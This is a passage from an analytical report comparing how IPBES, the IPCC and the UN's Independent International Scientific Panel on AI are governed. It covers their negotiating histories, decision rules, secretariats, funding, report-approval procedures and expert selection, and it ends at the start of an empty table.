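At Busan in 2010, delegates argued over how to word the biodiversity platform's link to the UN. Colombia, Brazil and Norway favoured the IPCC's wording, "under the auspices of". The United States, Iran and Algeria preferred "administered by", which was weaker and more precise, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *3rd Ad Hoc Intergovernmental and Multi-stakeholder Meeting* (2010). The Busan text used "administered by" but did not name the UN organisations that would administer the platform.

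The argument resumed in Panama City in April 2012 and nearly prevented the platform's founding. On the last day, Ghana, speaking for the African Group, proposed that the resolution also commit governments to turning the platform into an independent UN entity. Under the proposal, UNEP's Governing Council would send the decision to the General Assembly. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2012) lists Bolivia, Cuba, Venezuela and Nicaragua as supporters and the United States, Colombia, Brazil and Norway as opponents. Kenya, also speaking for the African Group, then said that founding the platform depended on linking it to this transformation.

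Several delegations thought the proposal came too early. Canada said there was no time to discuss it, and the Philippines pointed out that only the General Assembly could create a UN body. The African Group had asked for a UN body that was also independent, but UNEP's legal counsel said a UN entity could not be independent.

The African Group's motives are uncertain. Money may have been one, since at Busan South Africa and Uganda had wanted compulsory contributions, and a UN body might have had a claim on the UN's regular budget. Kenya also had an interest in a larger role for UNEP, which is based in Nairobi. Bolivia argued instead that a higher body, such as the General Assembly, should establish the platform.

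On the Saturday evening, Watson, who was chairing, told delegates he would end the meeting if they could not agree, and warned that they might then never establish IPBES. The African Group offered a softer text, in which the first plenary would invite UN bodies to help with the transformation. The United States rejected that too, because the platform would still have been moving towards joining the UN. Mexico ended the dispute by proposing that the first plenary "decide on the link with the UN system". This wording left the question open, and both the African Group and the United States accepted it.

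The United States had also proposed stating that the resolution "does not create an international organization under international law". An international organisation can usually sign contracts, employ staff and claim legal immunities in its own name, and its founding treaty may bind its members. Bolivia objected that the disclaimer would undermine the platform's credibility. Mexico, with Brazil's support, suggested saying only that the platform's decisions were not legally binding. The US delegation was so wary of obligations that it refused to accept "shall" anywhere in the rules of procedure and asked for "will" instead.

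IPBES is legally outside the UN, but it relies on UNEP for things that a full international organisation would do for itself. UNEP employs the staff, and in 2013 the plenary asked UNEP to conclude the agreement with Germany that allows the secretariat to work in Bonn, according to IPBES.

### Consensus, votes and money in IPBES

Governments found it just as hard to agree on how the plenary would take decisions. At Busan, several countries worried that consensus would not work where the science was very uncertain. Brazil refused to accept any text founding the platform unless it required consensus on matters of substance. Governments compromised by agreeing that the plenary "should in general take decisions by consensus", which allowed votes but did not specify when to hold them.

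In Panama, delegates discussed four versions of the decision-making rule and agreed on none. Most wanted consensus on substantive matters, while a few would have allowed a two-thirds vote. On procedural matters, they were split between a two-thirds and a simple majority. They also disagreed on how to tell the two kinds of matter apart. Switzerland and the United States wanted the budget to count as substantive, which under a consensus rule would have given every member a veto over spending.

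The meeting left the rule in square brackets, which usually mark text that negotiators have not agreed, and passed it to the first plenary. Egypt reasonably objected that the first plenary would need the rule to decide on the link with the UN. Under consensus, the United States alone could keep IPBES out of the UN, but the African Group and its allies might have won a vote.

Delegates were willing to vote when they had agreed on the procedure beforehand. They adopted special rules for choosing the secretariat's location. Seoul led in each of the first three rounds, but Bonn won the fourth by 47 votes to 43. South Korea accepted the result, though losing a secretariat is easier to accept than losing a vote on the platform's budget or legal status.

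At Busan, governments also disagreed about whether members should have to pay. Brazil, India, South Africa, Bangladesh and Uganda preferred prescribed contributions because they would be more predictable. The European Union, the United States and Mexico said they could not work with that option. Contributions became voluntary, so a donor that disliked the platform's work could stop paying without leaving.

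China, backed by South Africa, Colombia and Brazil, then tried to limit donors' discretion by having a core trust fund receive "all" voluntary contributions. The plenary would allocate whatever was in the fund, while donors could direct money they spent outside it. Japan, supported by the United States, the European Union, Mexico and Kenya, wanted to delete "all". The United States argued that the word would rule out a way of funding that had worked well for the IPCC. The Busan text left the word out.

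Still, delegates in Panama agreed that the plenary would oversee the allocation of a single trust fund. Brazil had been willing to accept one fund or several, as long as donors did not earmark their money.

The plenary also took firm control of the secretariat. UNEP, the UN's science and culture agency UNESCO, its food agency FAO and its development programme UNDP had offered to run the secretariat together. Under their plan, set out in UNEP's *Administering the secretariat for the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform* (2012), a management group of senior staff from the four agencies would have chosen the head of the secretariat in consultation with the bureau, and appraised that person's work. The head would have worked under the group's authority and the plenary's direction. China had already said in Panama that oversight of the secretariat should be left to the plenary, and the United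 States had stressed that it should be independent.

In January 2013 the IPBES plenary asked UNEP to provide the secretariat and decided that the staff, though employed by UNEP, would answer only to the plenary on policy and programme.

Governments agreed at Busan to periodic independent reviews of IPBES's efficiency and effectiveness, but only the participating states can dissolve the platform, because they founded it themselves. UNEP could still make its work very difficult by withdrawing the staff it provides.

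### The AI panel inside the United Nations

The AI panel has roughly the status that the African Group wanted for IPBES. The General Assembly established it "within the United Nations", a phrase added between the zero draft and the second revision. The panel is also "independent" by name, meaning that its members take no instructions and its findings need no UN approval. The word seems to contradict the advice of UNEP's counsel in Panama, but the counsel was presumably talking about legal separation from the UN. Legally, the AI panel is a creation of the Assembly, which wrote its mandate and can change it.

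The AI panel's 40 members decide on the science. They elect two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs and set up working groups as needed. The marked-up copy of the zero draft from CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, shows that the Secretary-General would have appointed the chairs of the panel's expert committee.

The Plenary on AI in the first revision would have given governments little more control over the panel's work than the General Assembly's dialogues with the panel do now. It would have had a say in appointments and chosen the date and place of the next Global Dialogue, but CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) does not list writing the panel's rules, directing its staff or allocating its money among the Plenary's powers. The IPBES plenary does all three.

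### The missing rules of procedure

A panel's rules of procedure cover matters such as conflicts of interest, report preparation, experts' roles and decision-making. In the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary writes these rules and the bureau mainly administers them. Resolution 79/325 requires the AI panel's members to disclose conflicts of interest and settles a few other points, but does not specify who writes the remaining rules.

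The zero draft had no clause on this either, though it covered much of what such rules normally would. Its expert committee would have defined research areas, created working groups, appointed their chairs and assigned members to them, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The first revision replaced the expert committee with a single 40-member panel, and the second gave less detail about the panel than earlier versions, as CADE noted at the time. The third revision restored only a line allowing the panel to set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

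Oweke attributes the gap to political expediency, arguing that governments adopted a vague resolution because they could not agree on an extensive set of principles for the panel. The drafting history gives this some support, since the text lost further detail in June 2025, when the co-facilitators were trying to finish. The G77 and China had also asked for a plenary like the IPCC's, which would have been the obvious body to write the rules. The co-facilitators turned down the request and did not give the task to anyone else.

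In Oweke's view, the co-chairs and vice-chairs must now write and administer the rules without guidance from governments. But the resolution does not give these officers authority over the other members. The United Kingdom advised the members to agree on procedures among themselves, assuming that all 40 would decide. This seems the better reading, although a few officers will probably do most of the drafting. Oweke points out that the members meet mainly online and that most are unfamiliar with UN procedure. They may therefore rely on the secretariat for advice, giving it the kind of influence that governments wanted to prevent.

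### Why no single UN office got the secretariat

The zero draft asked the Secretary-General to set up a secretariat drawing on the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), its telecommunications agency ITU, and UNESCO. ODET was less than three months old at the time. It had replaced the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy on 1 January 2025, after a General Assembly decision the previous month, according to Digital Watch's *United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*.

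The second revision deleted all three names. It asked the Secretary-General only for "appropriate Secretariat support" from across the UN system, "within existing resources and mandate". The third revision added the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI as one source of support. ITU and UNESCO jointly lead this group, which has more than 40 UN entities as members, according to the group's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance*.

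Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to give the secretariat to ODET alone because they distrusted UN agencies. Several agencies have overlapping mandates on AI and compete for shrinking donations. Some lobby governments to take negotiating positions that would expand the agencies' mandates, or interpret the rules in their own favour when giving advice. An office that ran the panel's secretariat alone would have gained an advantage in this competition and could have influenced the panel's work. Governments wanted the UN to provide administration and logistics and to stay out of the panel's procedures and reports.

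In 1987, the United States wanted WMO to sponsor the IPCC jointly with UNEP so that UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, would not control it. The founders of IPBES could more safely rely on one agency because a plenary of governments would direct the staff. Governments had no such body for the AI panel, so spreading the work across the UN was one of the few safeguards left against control by a single agency.

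According to the United Nations FAQ, ODET and its head, Amandeep Gill, still coordinate the secretariat, which includes members from ITU and UNESCO. The co-facilitators had removed all three organisations from the draft. The FAQ also describes a wider role than Oweke's account does, including "other substantive support" if the panel requests it, but states that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work. The resolution has no clause like the one in IPBES that makes the staff accountable to the panel. The staff work for the Secretary-General or for their own agencies.

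The Secretary-General also has the most say over money. The UN must support the panel "within existing resources", so the Secretary-General has to divert staff time and money from other uses. States, companies, foundations and other donors may contribute voluntarily. The third revision added a requirement to make these contributions public, and the Assembly kept it. Others can therefore see whether a technology company is funding the panel's work, but the resolution does not prevent the company from doing so or from earmarking its money. The resolution also does not set up a trust fund or name anyone to allocate donations.

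### The review at the eighty-second session

The co-facilitators changed the clause on the panel's future several times. Their elements paper of February 2025 provided that the panel's structure "may be reviewed" during the Assembly's eighty-second session, as part of its review of the Global Digital Compact. The zero draft made this review compulsory, and it remained compulsory in the second revision. The third revision made it optional again but allowed the Assembly to consider and decide on the "continuation" of the panel's terms of reference. This wording went into the resolution almost unchanged.

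The clause gives governments that are unhappy with the panel, including those that wanted a plenary, an agreed occasion to reopen its terms. It is not a sunset clause, which would end the panel automatically unless the Assembly renewed it. The United Nations resolution sets no end date, so the panel presumably continues if the Assembly takes no decision. The Assembly can already amend its own resolutions at any time, so the clause gives it no new power.

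The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 for three years. It could change or end the panel's mandate before those terms finish, at its eighty-second session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028. The zero draft had allowed members to serve a second term and had staggered the first appointments to the expert committee for continuity. The resolution has neither provision, so all 40 terms end together unless the Assembly decides otherwise.

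A single government has less power over this decision than it would in a body that works by consensus. In Panama, US opposition was enough to stop the African Group's proposal. The General Assembly, however, can vote, as it did when it appointed the panel's members over US objections. The United States therefore could not end the panel alone, but the panel's supporters also could not veto a majority that wanted to end it.

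### The five powers compared

| Power | IPCC | IPBES | AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| To decide | Plenary of governments, with a small bureau to coordinate the work | Plenary of member states, in general by consensus | The 40 members on scientific matters; the General Assembly on the mandate and appointments |
| To write the rules of procedure | Plenary | Plenary | Nobody named in the resolution; the task falls to the members and their elected officers |
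| To direct the secretariat | WMO hosts the staff; the founding resolution does not cover who directs them | Plenary on policy and programme; UNEP employs the staff | The Secretary-General, through ODET with ITU and UNESCO; the panel can request support |
| To allocate money | Not covered in the founding resolution; governments contribute voluntarily | Plenary, through a single trust fund of voluntary contributions | The Secretary-General for existing UN resources; nobody named for voluntary contributions |
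| To end or renew the body | Governing bodies of WMO and UNEP, which renewed it in 1990 and 1991 | The member states | The General Assembly, which may decide at its eighty-second session |

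## Who approves the text of a report

The rules on approving reports give governments more direct influence over what scientists publish than any other rules a plenary writes. In the IPCC and IPBES, governments agree on the wording of each report's summary for policymakers. The AI panel's members publish their reports without needing any government's approval.

### Review, acceptance and approval

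An IPCC report goes through four procedures, which give governments very different amounts of power. In expert review, specialists comment on the draft chapters. In government review, officials comment in writing on a later draft. The authors decide what to change in response to both sets of comments. Governments then meet in a plenary, where they accept the full report without going through its wording. They approve the summary line by line, discussing each sentence with the authors present until nobody objects to it.

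Suppose a draft contained the sentence "Burning fossil fuels is the main cause of the warming since 1950", and an oil-exporting country disliked it.

| Procedure | What the country could do about the sentence |
|---|---|
| Expert review | Nothing as a government. An expert whom it had nominated could argue that the studies support only "a major cause", and the authors would decide. |
| Government review | Ask the authors to write "human activities" instead of "burning fossil fuels". They could refuse. |
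| Acceptance of the full report | Object to the report as a whole. It could not edit the sentence. |
| Line-by-line approval of the summary | Withhold agreement until the other delegates accepted "human activities", added a caveat or dropped the sentence. The full report could keep the original point. |

Governments therefore have the most control over the part that busy officials are most likely to read. In the IPCC's sixth assessment, the summary of the synthesis report is 34 pages long and the full assessment is about 8,000 (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025, *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*).

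### How the IPCC came to approve its summaries

Agrawala found that the IPCC's founding resolution has no procedure for approving reports and that governments did not discuss peer review at the panel's first plenary in November 1988. The bureau first discussed peer review in February 1989. At that time, the working group on science planned to use outside reviewers, while the working group on impacts planned to rely on its own contributors.

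A year later, with the drafts nearly finished, the bureau decided that both groups needed peer review but let each choose the form. It set no requirement for the group on responses, which consisted mostly of lawyers and negotiators, because it thought the standards of a scientific journal could not realistically apply to them. The panel had no formal rules on who should review a draft and no money to run a stricter system.

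Governments reviewed and approved the summaries of all three IPCC working groups before the first assessment came out in 1990, although no written rule yet required it. The practice probably arose because the plenary consisted of government representatives and somebody had to agree to release the reports.

The plenary that completed the first assessment, in Sundsvall, Sweden, in August 1990, nearly broke down. A British diplomat who attended recalled that it ended at four in the morning, a day late, with most delegates gathered at the podium, shouting at each other.

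The IPCC wrote formal rules over the next three years, as its text became more consequential. The General Assembly had set up a committee to negotiate a climate convention, and the panel was preparing an interim report for the negotiators. Lobbying groups for the US fossil-fuel industry had begun to follow the panel closely and attack its credibility. In August 1991 the bureau told the working groups to seek the widest possible peer review so that the interim report "may find acceptance by governments".

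In November 1992, a task force advised the plenary to use the same review procedures in all three working groups and to specify how those procedures applied to summaries. In June 1993, the plenary adopted formal rules that required a first review by experts and a second by all member governments and the experts from the first round. Under these rules, every IPCC report would also have a summary for policymakers, which governments would approve line by line in a plenary of the relevant working group. In 1999, the IPCC adopted fuller procedures, which use "approval" only for line-by-line agreement and "acceptance" for full reports.

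Peer review had grown very large by the IPCC's second assessment, of 1995. Between 20 and 60 experts commented on each draft chapter about impacts, for a total of about 700 people from 58 countries. Agrawala, who had worked on that assessment, describes several weaknesses in this process. US industry groups submitted identical comments through individual experts, non-governmental organisations and the US government's own review, which made a minority opinion look more common than it was. Because reviewers who agreed with a conclusion rarely said so, authors heard mostly from people who wanted changes. Authors also had wide discretion to ignore comments.

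That discretion may have contributed to the IPCC's first failed approval. A draft chapter on the social costs of climate change valued a human life at $1.5 million in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and at $150,000 in developing countries. In July 1995, the plenary did not approve the report of the working group responsible. Agrawala thinks that closer outside supervision of how the authors handled comments could have avoided this. Governments caught a problem that had passed peer review, although they presumably objected as much on moral grounds as on scientific ones.

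### What IPBES took from the IPCC

Governments founded IPBES in April 2012 without a rule for taking decisions, which left open how its plenary would approve a report. The plenary adopted procedures for preparing reports at its second session, in Antalya, Turkey, in December 2013. These procedures closely follow the IPCC's. Experts review the first draft, and both experts and governments review the second. The plenary then accepts the full report and approves the summary line by line.

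IPBES wrote these procedures within 20 months of its founding, while the IPCC took more than four years to put line-by-line approval into its rules. The IPBES founders could copy a procedure that governments already knew, but they also copied its main drawback, which is that one government can hold up a summary. The Busan agreement of 2010 had left room for votes in the plenary, but the procedures require consensus on the text of a summary.

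Oweke points out that experts in both bodies still assess the evidence and draft the reports. An IPBES assessment takes about three years, roughly half as long as an IPCC cycle, even though it goes through the same kinds of review and approval. Line-by-line approval alone therefore cannot explain why the IPCC takes so long.

### What governments have instead in the AI panel

In February 2025, the G77 and China requested a plenary like the IPCC's, which would presumably have approved the AI panel's reports. The co-facilitators instead offered governments several ways to comment on the panel's work.

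Under the United Nations elements paper of 28 February, the panel would publish its reports before each Global Dialogue, so governments would see a report only once it was finished. They could then use the Dialogue to suggest subjects for future assessments.

According to CADE, the March zero draft would have let the expert committee assign government-elected members of the advisory committee to working groups. This would have brought them closer to the writing, but they would have served in their personal capacity, not as government delegates.

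The first revision created the Plenary on AI. It also included a request for the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue to pass on participants' suggestions to the panel, CADE reported. The second revision removed the Plenary and cut the panel's yearly progress reports from two to one.

In June, the third revision (United Nations, 2025) allowed a second dialogue each year. In July, the fourth (United Nations, 2025) specified that the panel's co-chairs would take part.

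The General Assembly kept that wording. The purpose of the dialogues is "to hear views", and the resolution does not require the panel to show governments a draft, answer their comments or change anything in response. Governments do not vote on the text, and according to the United Nations FAQ, the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

In 2026, governments also had little time to secure substantial changes to the preliminary report through a dialogue. The Assembly met the co-chairs on 19 June, and the panel launched the report twelve days later, on 1 July. Governments could still have influenced later reports.

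### The Oxford Martin proposal

In April 2025, while governments were debating the zero draft, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a compromise between line-by-line approval and no approval at all. Their paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed that the General Assembly elect an advisory council of 40 states for three-year terms. Each region might have three or four reserved seats, with the others open to any country, and by custom the council would include the leading AI countries.

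A committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would write the annual report. The council could change the wording only by a two-thirds vote, which means 27 states if all 40 voted. Any single state on the council could add a dissenting footnote. The council would try to approve the final report by consensus, but a two-thirds majority would be enough.

Morse and colleagues wanted to give governments a stake in the report without letting a few of them block it. They expected states to publicise and use a report they had supported. They rejected the IPCC's consensus rule mainly because AI changes quickly and the panel would have to report every year. They also argued that the AI panel would cover a broader range of issues than a traditional scientific panel, and pointed out that the General Assembly decides its most important questions by a two-thirds majority. The footnotes resemble the reservations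 a state can make when it joins a treaty without accepting every paragraph.

Agrawala had suggested part of this for the IPCC in 1997. Governments would still have approved summaries line by line, but a large majority could have overruled objections from one or two countries. Usually only one or two countries stalled approval or weakened the text.

In the IPCC, a single government can keep a sentence out of the summary. The Oxford Martin plan would instead have made it hard for governments to change what the experts wrote, because 14 states on the proposed council could have blocked an amendment that the other 26 wanted. Those 14 could also have denied the whole report the two-thirds majority it needed, so the plan did not remove the risk of deadlock.

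The council could have amended the annual report itself, whereas governments in the IPCC's plenary edit only the summary. With 27 votes, states could have overruled the experts on a scientific finding, and the more than 150 UN members without a seat would have had no vote. This would have been hard to reconcile with the independence the Global Digital Compact had promised. The co-facilitators left the council out of their later drafts.

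### How the panel's members agree on a report

The AI panel's members had to work out how to agree among themselves while writing their first report. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told them that within a few months they would establish their working methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

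The panel finished a preliminary report in about three months. It held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 virtual meetings, which the co-chairs facilitated (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Three staff members of the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and answered to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. The report also lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including ITU, UNESCO and the UN human rights office. Governments had wanted the UN to stay out of the panel's reports, so the involvement of UN staff may bother some of them, though the panel states that it had full discretion over the content.

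The members agreed on the report by "broad consensus", and the panel does not expect any of them to endorse every point. According to the disclaimer, their agreement is broad "but not unilateral", which presumably means "not unanimous". Broad consensus is a looser standard than line-by-line approval, under which any delegate can object to a single sentence. It allows 40 people from different disciplines to publish quickly, but readers cannot tell how many members disagreed with a finding or who they were.

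A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not explained how it decides what to write when members disagree, although its task includes documenting disagreement. They asked it to publish its threshold for consensus, its treatment of minority views and records of its deliberations. They also thought it unclear whether governments would filter the panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries. This second criticism is weaker, because neither the resolution nor the panel's own statement gives governments a part in approving the text, which largely settles the question.

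In 2025, Morse and colleagues suggested that the experts include all credible positions in the annual report and agree on it by consensus, while a two-thirds majority could approve working group reports. This would have made the experts' disagreements easier to see, but somebody would still have had to decide which positions were credible.

Outside review is also less developed than in the IPCC. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls its preliminary report a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, so most of that consultation comes after publication. The IPCC holds two rounds of review before publication, and writing and reviewing a report typically takes one and a half to two years. The AI panel could not fit that into a yearly cycle, but it could publish a draft for comment a few weeks before finishing its annual report. The NYU Center on International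 Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the panel has also started to issue thematic briefs. Oweke notes that these get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

### Whether approval is worth the cost

The main argument for line-by-line approval is that governments find it harder to disown a text they have agreed to. Buck and colleagues observe that in UN climate negotiations, countries usually do not question the IPCC's approved summaries. Negotiators can then argue about what to do without first having to agree on the science.

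A government that has approved a report's summary can still decline to support the report in a negotiation. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. That December, at the climate talks in Katowice, Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and wanted only to take note of it. Still, having approved the summary made it awkward for them to attack the findings.

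Approval also gives weaker countries a way to hold authors to account. According to Agrawala, the plenary is often the only place where many governments, especially in developing countries, can openly ask whether the IPCC considered their experts' comments. The 1995 dispute over the value of a life shows why this might matter to them. Governments can ask the AI panel's co-chairs similar questions in the General Assembly's dialogues, but the panel can publish even if the answers don't satisfy them.

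The most serious drawback is dilution. Agrawala describes carefully hedged summaries that reflect the lowest common denominator. Small island states push for stronger warnings, while oil producers want more emphasis on uncertainty and on gases other than carbon dioxide. Developing countries want the summaries to stress rich countries' past emissions, and rich countries want them to stress developing countries' future emissions. All of these points may be accurate, so the authors cannot settle the argument by correcting a mistake.

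Governments can also remove accurate information. In Berlin in April 2014, they cut figures from the summary of an IPCC report on reducing emissions. The figures grouped countries by income, and some governments worried about how negotiators might use the groupings in talks on a new climate agreement. Specialists could still find the figures in the full report, but anyone who read only the summary missed them.

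Hedging is sometimes justified, however. Agrawala considers the IPCC's cautious conclusions more scientifically defensible than the limits on warming that the Bellagio workshop proposed in 1987. Experts can also overstate their case, and a delegate who demands evidence for a sentence may improve it.

Critics of approval sometimes overstate the evidence that it delays reports. The Sundsvall meeting finished a day late. In March 2023, in Interlaken, Switzerland, governments needed about two extra days to approve the summary of the sixth assessment's synthesis report. These overruns are exhausting and may favour large delegations that can work in shifts, but they are short compared with the years authors spend on a report. A longer delay is possible if approval fails altogether, as it did in July 1995.

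Even a short approval session would be a burden for a panel that reports every year. The 193 governments would need time to study the draft and would have to send delegates who understood it. If the session failed, the panel could have nothing to present at the Global Dialogue, which has a fixed date.

Governments could still add an approval step when they review the panel's terms at the session that starts in September 2027. The IPCC's history suggests that pressure for one may grow if the panel's findings begin to affect negotiations. The co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027, have to seek common understandings among governments on priorities for AI governance. Delegations may pay closer attention to the panel's wording if others quote it in those talks. An approval step would probably be hard to remove. Agrawala doubted in 1997 that anyone could take line-by-line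 approval away from governments that had become used to it, and they still use it in the IPCC.

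## How the experts are chosen

Governments that cannot edit a panel's reports can still influence them through the choice of experts who write them. Candidates are nominated and then selected. Rules on balance restrict the selection, for example by region or gender, and rules on conflicts of interest deal with experts whose jobs, money or loyalties might bias their judgement.

The three panels apply these steps to different people. The IPCC has government representatives in its plenary, chairs who run its working groups, and authors who write its reports. IPBES also has an elected body of scientists, the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel (MEP), which carries out its scientific and technical functions. The AI panel has only its 40 members, who are themselves responsible for its reports, so how they are chosen matters more.

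### Representatives, chairs and authors in the IPCC

Each government chose its own representative to the IPCC. WMO's council had called this choice the governments' "sole prerogative", so nobody else nominated or screened the representatives. Deciding which governments should take part was harder. In the March 1988 letter proposing the panel, WMO's Secretary-General, Godwin Obasi, said he wanted it to include the major emitters of greenhouse gases and countries with scientific expertise, with a fair spread of regions, but to be small enough to function effectively. Agrawala calls these goals inconsistent. At the first plenary that November, governments gave each working group a small core membership, but they abandoned the idea within a year so that more developing countries could join.

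Governments had divided the chairs of the IPCC's three working groups among themselves before the first plenary met. The British and Soviet chairs, John Houghton and Yuri Izrael, were WMO veterans, while the American chair, Fred Bernthal, was a State Department official. In Agrawala's view, the allocation reflected both technical strength and political power.

This way of choosing chairs caused problems in the group on impacts. Western scientists worried about how the Soviets were managing it, and the bureau had to press for a wider range of experts to review its chapters. A search for the best-qualified chair might have avoided these problems, but the Soviet Union might have taken less interest in a panel that gave it no senior post.

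Governments had less control over the choice of authors. After the plenary had set the agenda, each working group invited nominations from governments, international bodies and non-governmental organisations. The group's chair then chose the writing teams with the help of a small technical staff. A government could nominate a scientist but could not insist on an appointment. It influenced the final choice mostly indirectly, through the earlier deal on who would chair the group.

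The IPCC's current conflict-of-interest rules apply to individuals. According to Tucker and colleagues, experts disclose their interests confidentially, and a standing committee reviews the disclosures.

### Developing countries in the early IPCC

Bolin had argued that developing countries would not trust an assessment made without them, but few took part at first. Agrawala counted 14 countries from outside the OECD at the IPCC's first plenary in 1988. The number rose to 48 in 1990, when the IPCC completed its first assessment, and to 98 in 1995, when it completed the second.

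Agrawala considers this an unqualified success in getting governments involved. However, the figures count delegations at plenaries, so they measure how many governments helped oversee the work, not how many scientists helped write it. They are also an imperfect measure of developing countries' participation, because several Eastern European states were also outside the OECD.

The IPCC's bureau discussed the low participation of developing countries at almost every session from 1989 to 1996. A sub-group led by A. Al-Gain of Saudi Arabia, with members from Brazil, Senegal and Zimbabwe, took up the issue first. A larger committee under Jean Ripert of France reported in August 1990 that many of these countries had few trained scientists and little money, and that ministries with a stake in climate change often failed to coordinate. Their governments also lacked information about climate change.

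An invitation to nominate experts was of limited use to developing countries, so the IPCC began to pay for their experts' travel. In 1989 it spent about $254,000 on 85 trips by 80 of these experts. Travel for experts from developing countries later made up almost half of the annual spending from the IPCC's trust fund.

Finding the experts was also difficult. A task force pointed out in 1992 that some of them might not appear in the open literature, and advised the IPCC to make a special effort to get their names from their governments. This gave scientists who published little abroad a way to be chosen, but it also made them more dependent on a ministry's goodwill than a well-known professor in Europe would be.

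In 1993 the IPCC plenary adopted quotas. Every chapter of the second assessment had to have at least one lead author from a developing country. Each working group would have two scientists as co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The IPCC also had to pay for at least one developing-country expert to attend each meeting of a chapter's writing team.

Agrawala judges the effort a partial success. Data on climate impacts in developing countries remained scarce, and authors often drew global conclusions from studies of a few rich countries. A quota for authors could not solve this, because an assessment can only use existing research.

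### One scientific body or two in IPBES

The founders of IPBES spent much more time on its scientific leadership than the founders of the IPCC had. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, in Panama City in April 2012 they first had to choose between two structures: a single enlarged bureau for both administration and science, or a small bureau for administration and a separate, larger panel for science.

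The European Union, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey, Cuba and Egypt were among those that wanted a single body, which they expected to be less cumbersome and to produce more coherent work. Japan, Brazil, the United States, China, Mexico and others preferred two, partly because a separate panel would make the scientific work more independent. The African Group proposed a hybrid. Brazil, China and the United States agreed on this even though they had disagreed at Busan about who should identify new topics for the platform. They may have had different reasons, since a separate panel suited both governments that wanted to protect the scientists and those that wanted to keep scientists out of administration.

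Delegates decided on two bodies. Watson, who was chairing the meeting, then proposed a ten-person bureau and a "multidisciplinary scientific expert panel" of 25 to 35 members.

China, Argentina and Bolivia asked to remove the word "scientific" from the panel's name to allow a broader approach. Chile, the European Union and Colombia wanted to keep it. Delegates removed the word and agreed to define the terms in the rules of procedure. The Bulletin's analysts interpreted the removal as a correction by negotiators who felt that the talks had lost sight of policy. The change also fitted the wider role that several countries wanted for indigenous and local knowledge, whose holders may not be scientists.

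The meeting also debated who should lead the new panel. Chile and Norway wanted its chair to have significant scientific expertise. Canada and Switzerland wanted the same person to chair both bodies, which Canada thought would give IPBES more credibility.

### UN regions or biogeographical regions

The dispute over regions was about how far the experts should represent countries. The UN sorts its member countries into five regional groups, which agree on candidates for elected posts. These groups are political, and the Western one includes both Norway and Australia, which share few wild species. Brazil instead proposed drawing the MEP's members from biogeographical regions, which are areas with distinctive sets of plants and animals.

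Brazil, supported by the United States, argued that the MEP had to be independent of national interests. Governments could protect those interests in the plenary, which would take the formal decisions. Brazil had earlier insisted at Busan on consensus in the plenary and on government control over new topics. The two positions are consistent, because a government that is confident of its control over the plenary can let the scientists be independent.

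Governments also considered other ways to divide the world into regions. Switzerland and Fiji supported a modified version of the regions used in CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, and Mexico also favoured a division outside the UN system. The African Group, Norway, Thailand and India preferred the UN regions, at least initially, so that the platform could start work.

The UN groups had a practical advantage because they already met and had experience agreeing on candidates. Biogeographical regions have no such groups, and their borders can run through a country. The plenary would have needed to invent a nomination procedure before it could hold an election.

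Countries also disagreed on how many members each region should have. The African Group, Switzerland, Brazil and Fiji wanted every region to have the same number, while the United States and Pakistan wanted the number to vary by region.

China, supported by Bolivia, wanted governments to keep working between sessions on the regions and the size of IPBES's Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, and wanted the meeting's report to list all the options so that the first plenary could reconsider them. It later warned that some regions might not be able to find ten nominees, and that nobody had decided how to choose among the nominees. It also argued that nominees should need experience of international work on science and policy, but not experience of leading it. Not requiring leadership would have helped countries whose scientists had rarely held senior international posts.

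Most delegations, including China's, accepted the UN regions as an interim arrangement. Bolivia then wanted to describe the MEP itself as interim. The United States objected, and delegates agreed to call only the MEP's first members interim. A later dispute about regions could therefore change the MEP's membership without reopening the question of whether it should exist.

At the first IPBES plenary, in Bonn in January 2013, governments elected 25 members to the expert panel, five from each UN region. Brazil's argument for independence had not persuaded enough countries to change these regional divisions, and the regional groups of governments kept control of nominations.

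Conflicts of interest received almost no attention in Panama. Switzerland considered the subject important for the platform's credibility and suggested a placeholder in the text so that governments could return to it.

### From two committees to one panel of 40

According to CADE, the zero draft that opened negotiations on the AI panel also proposed two bodies, one of 20 appointed experts and one of 40 elected advisers. Governments could have elected the advisers, but the appointed experts would have been in charge.

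In the first revision, the co-facilitators merged these into a single panel of 40 and had the 20-person appointment committee choose its members. According to CADE, the Plenary on AI would have elected ten of the committee's members and the Secretary-General would have named the other ten. If the committee had decided by majority, neither group could have chosen a panel member without votes from the other.

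The Plenary on AI was to elect half of the committee's members. When the co-facilitators removed the Plenary in June, they would have needed someone else to elect those members, which may be one reason they removed the committee too. They instead gave the Secretary-General the task of holding an open call and recommending 40 candidates for the Assembly to appoint.

This basic procedure stayed the same from the second revision to the final text, but the details changed in every draft. The table shows the details in the second, third and fourth revisions and in the final United Nations resolution.

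| | Second revision, 4 June | Third revision, 24 June | Fourth revision, 17 July | Resolution, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
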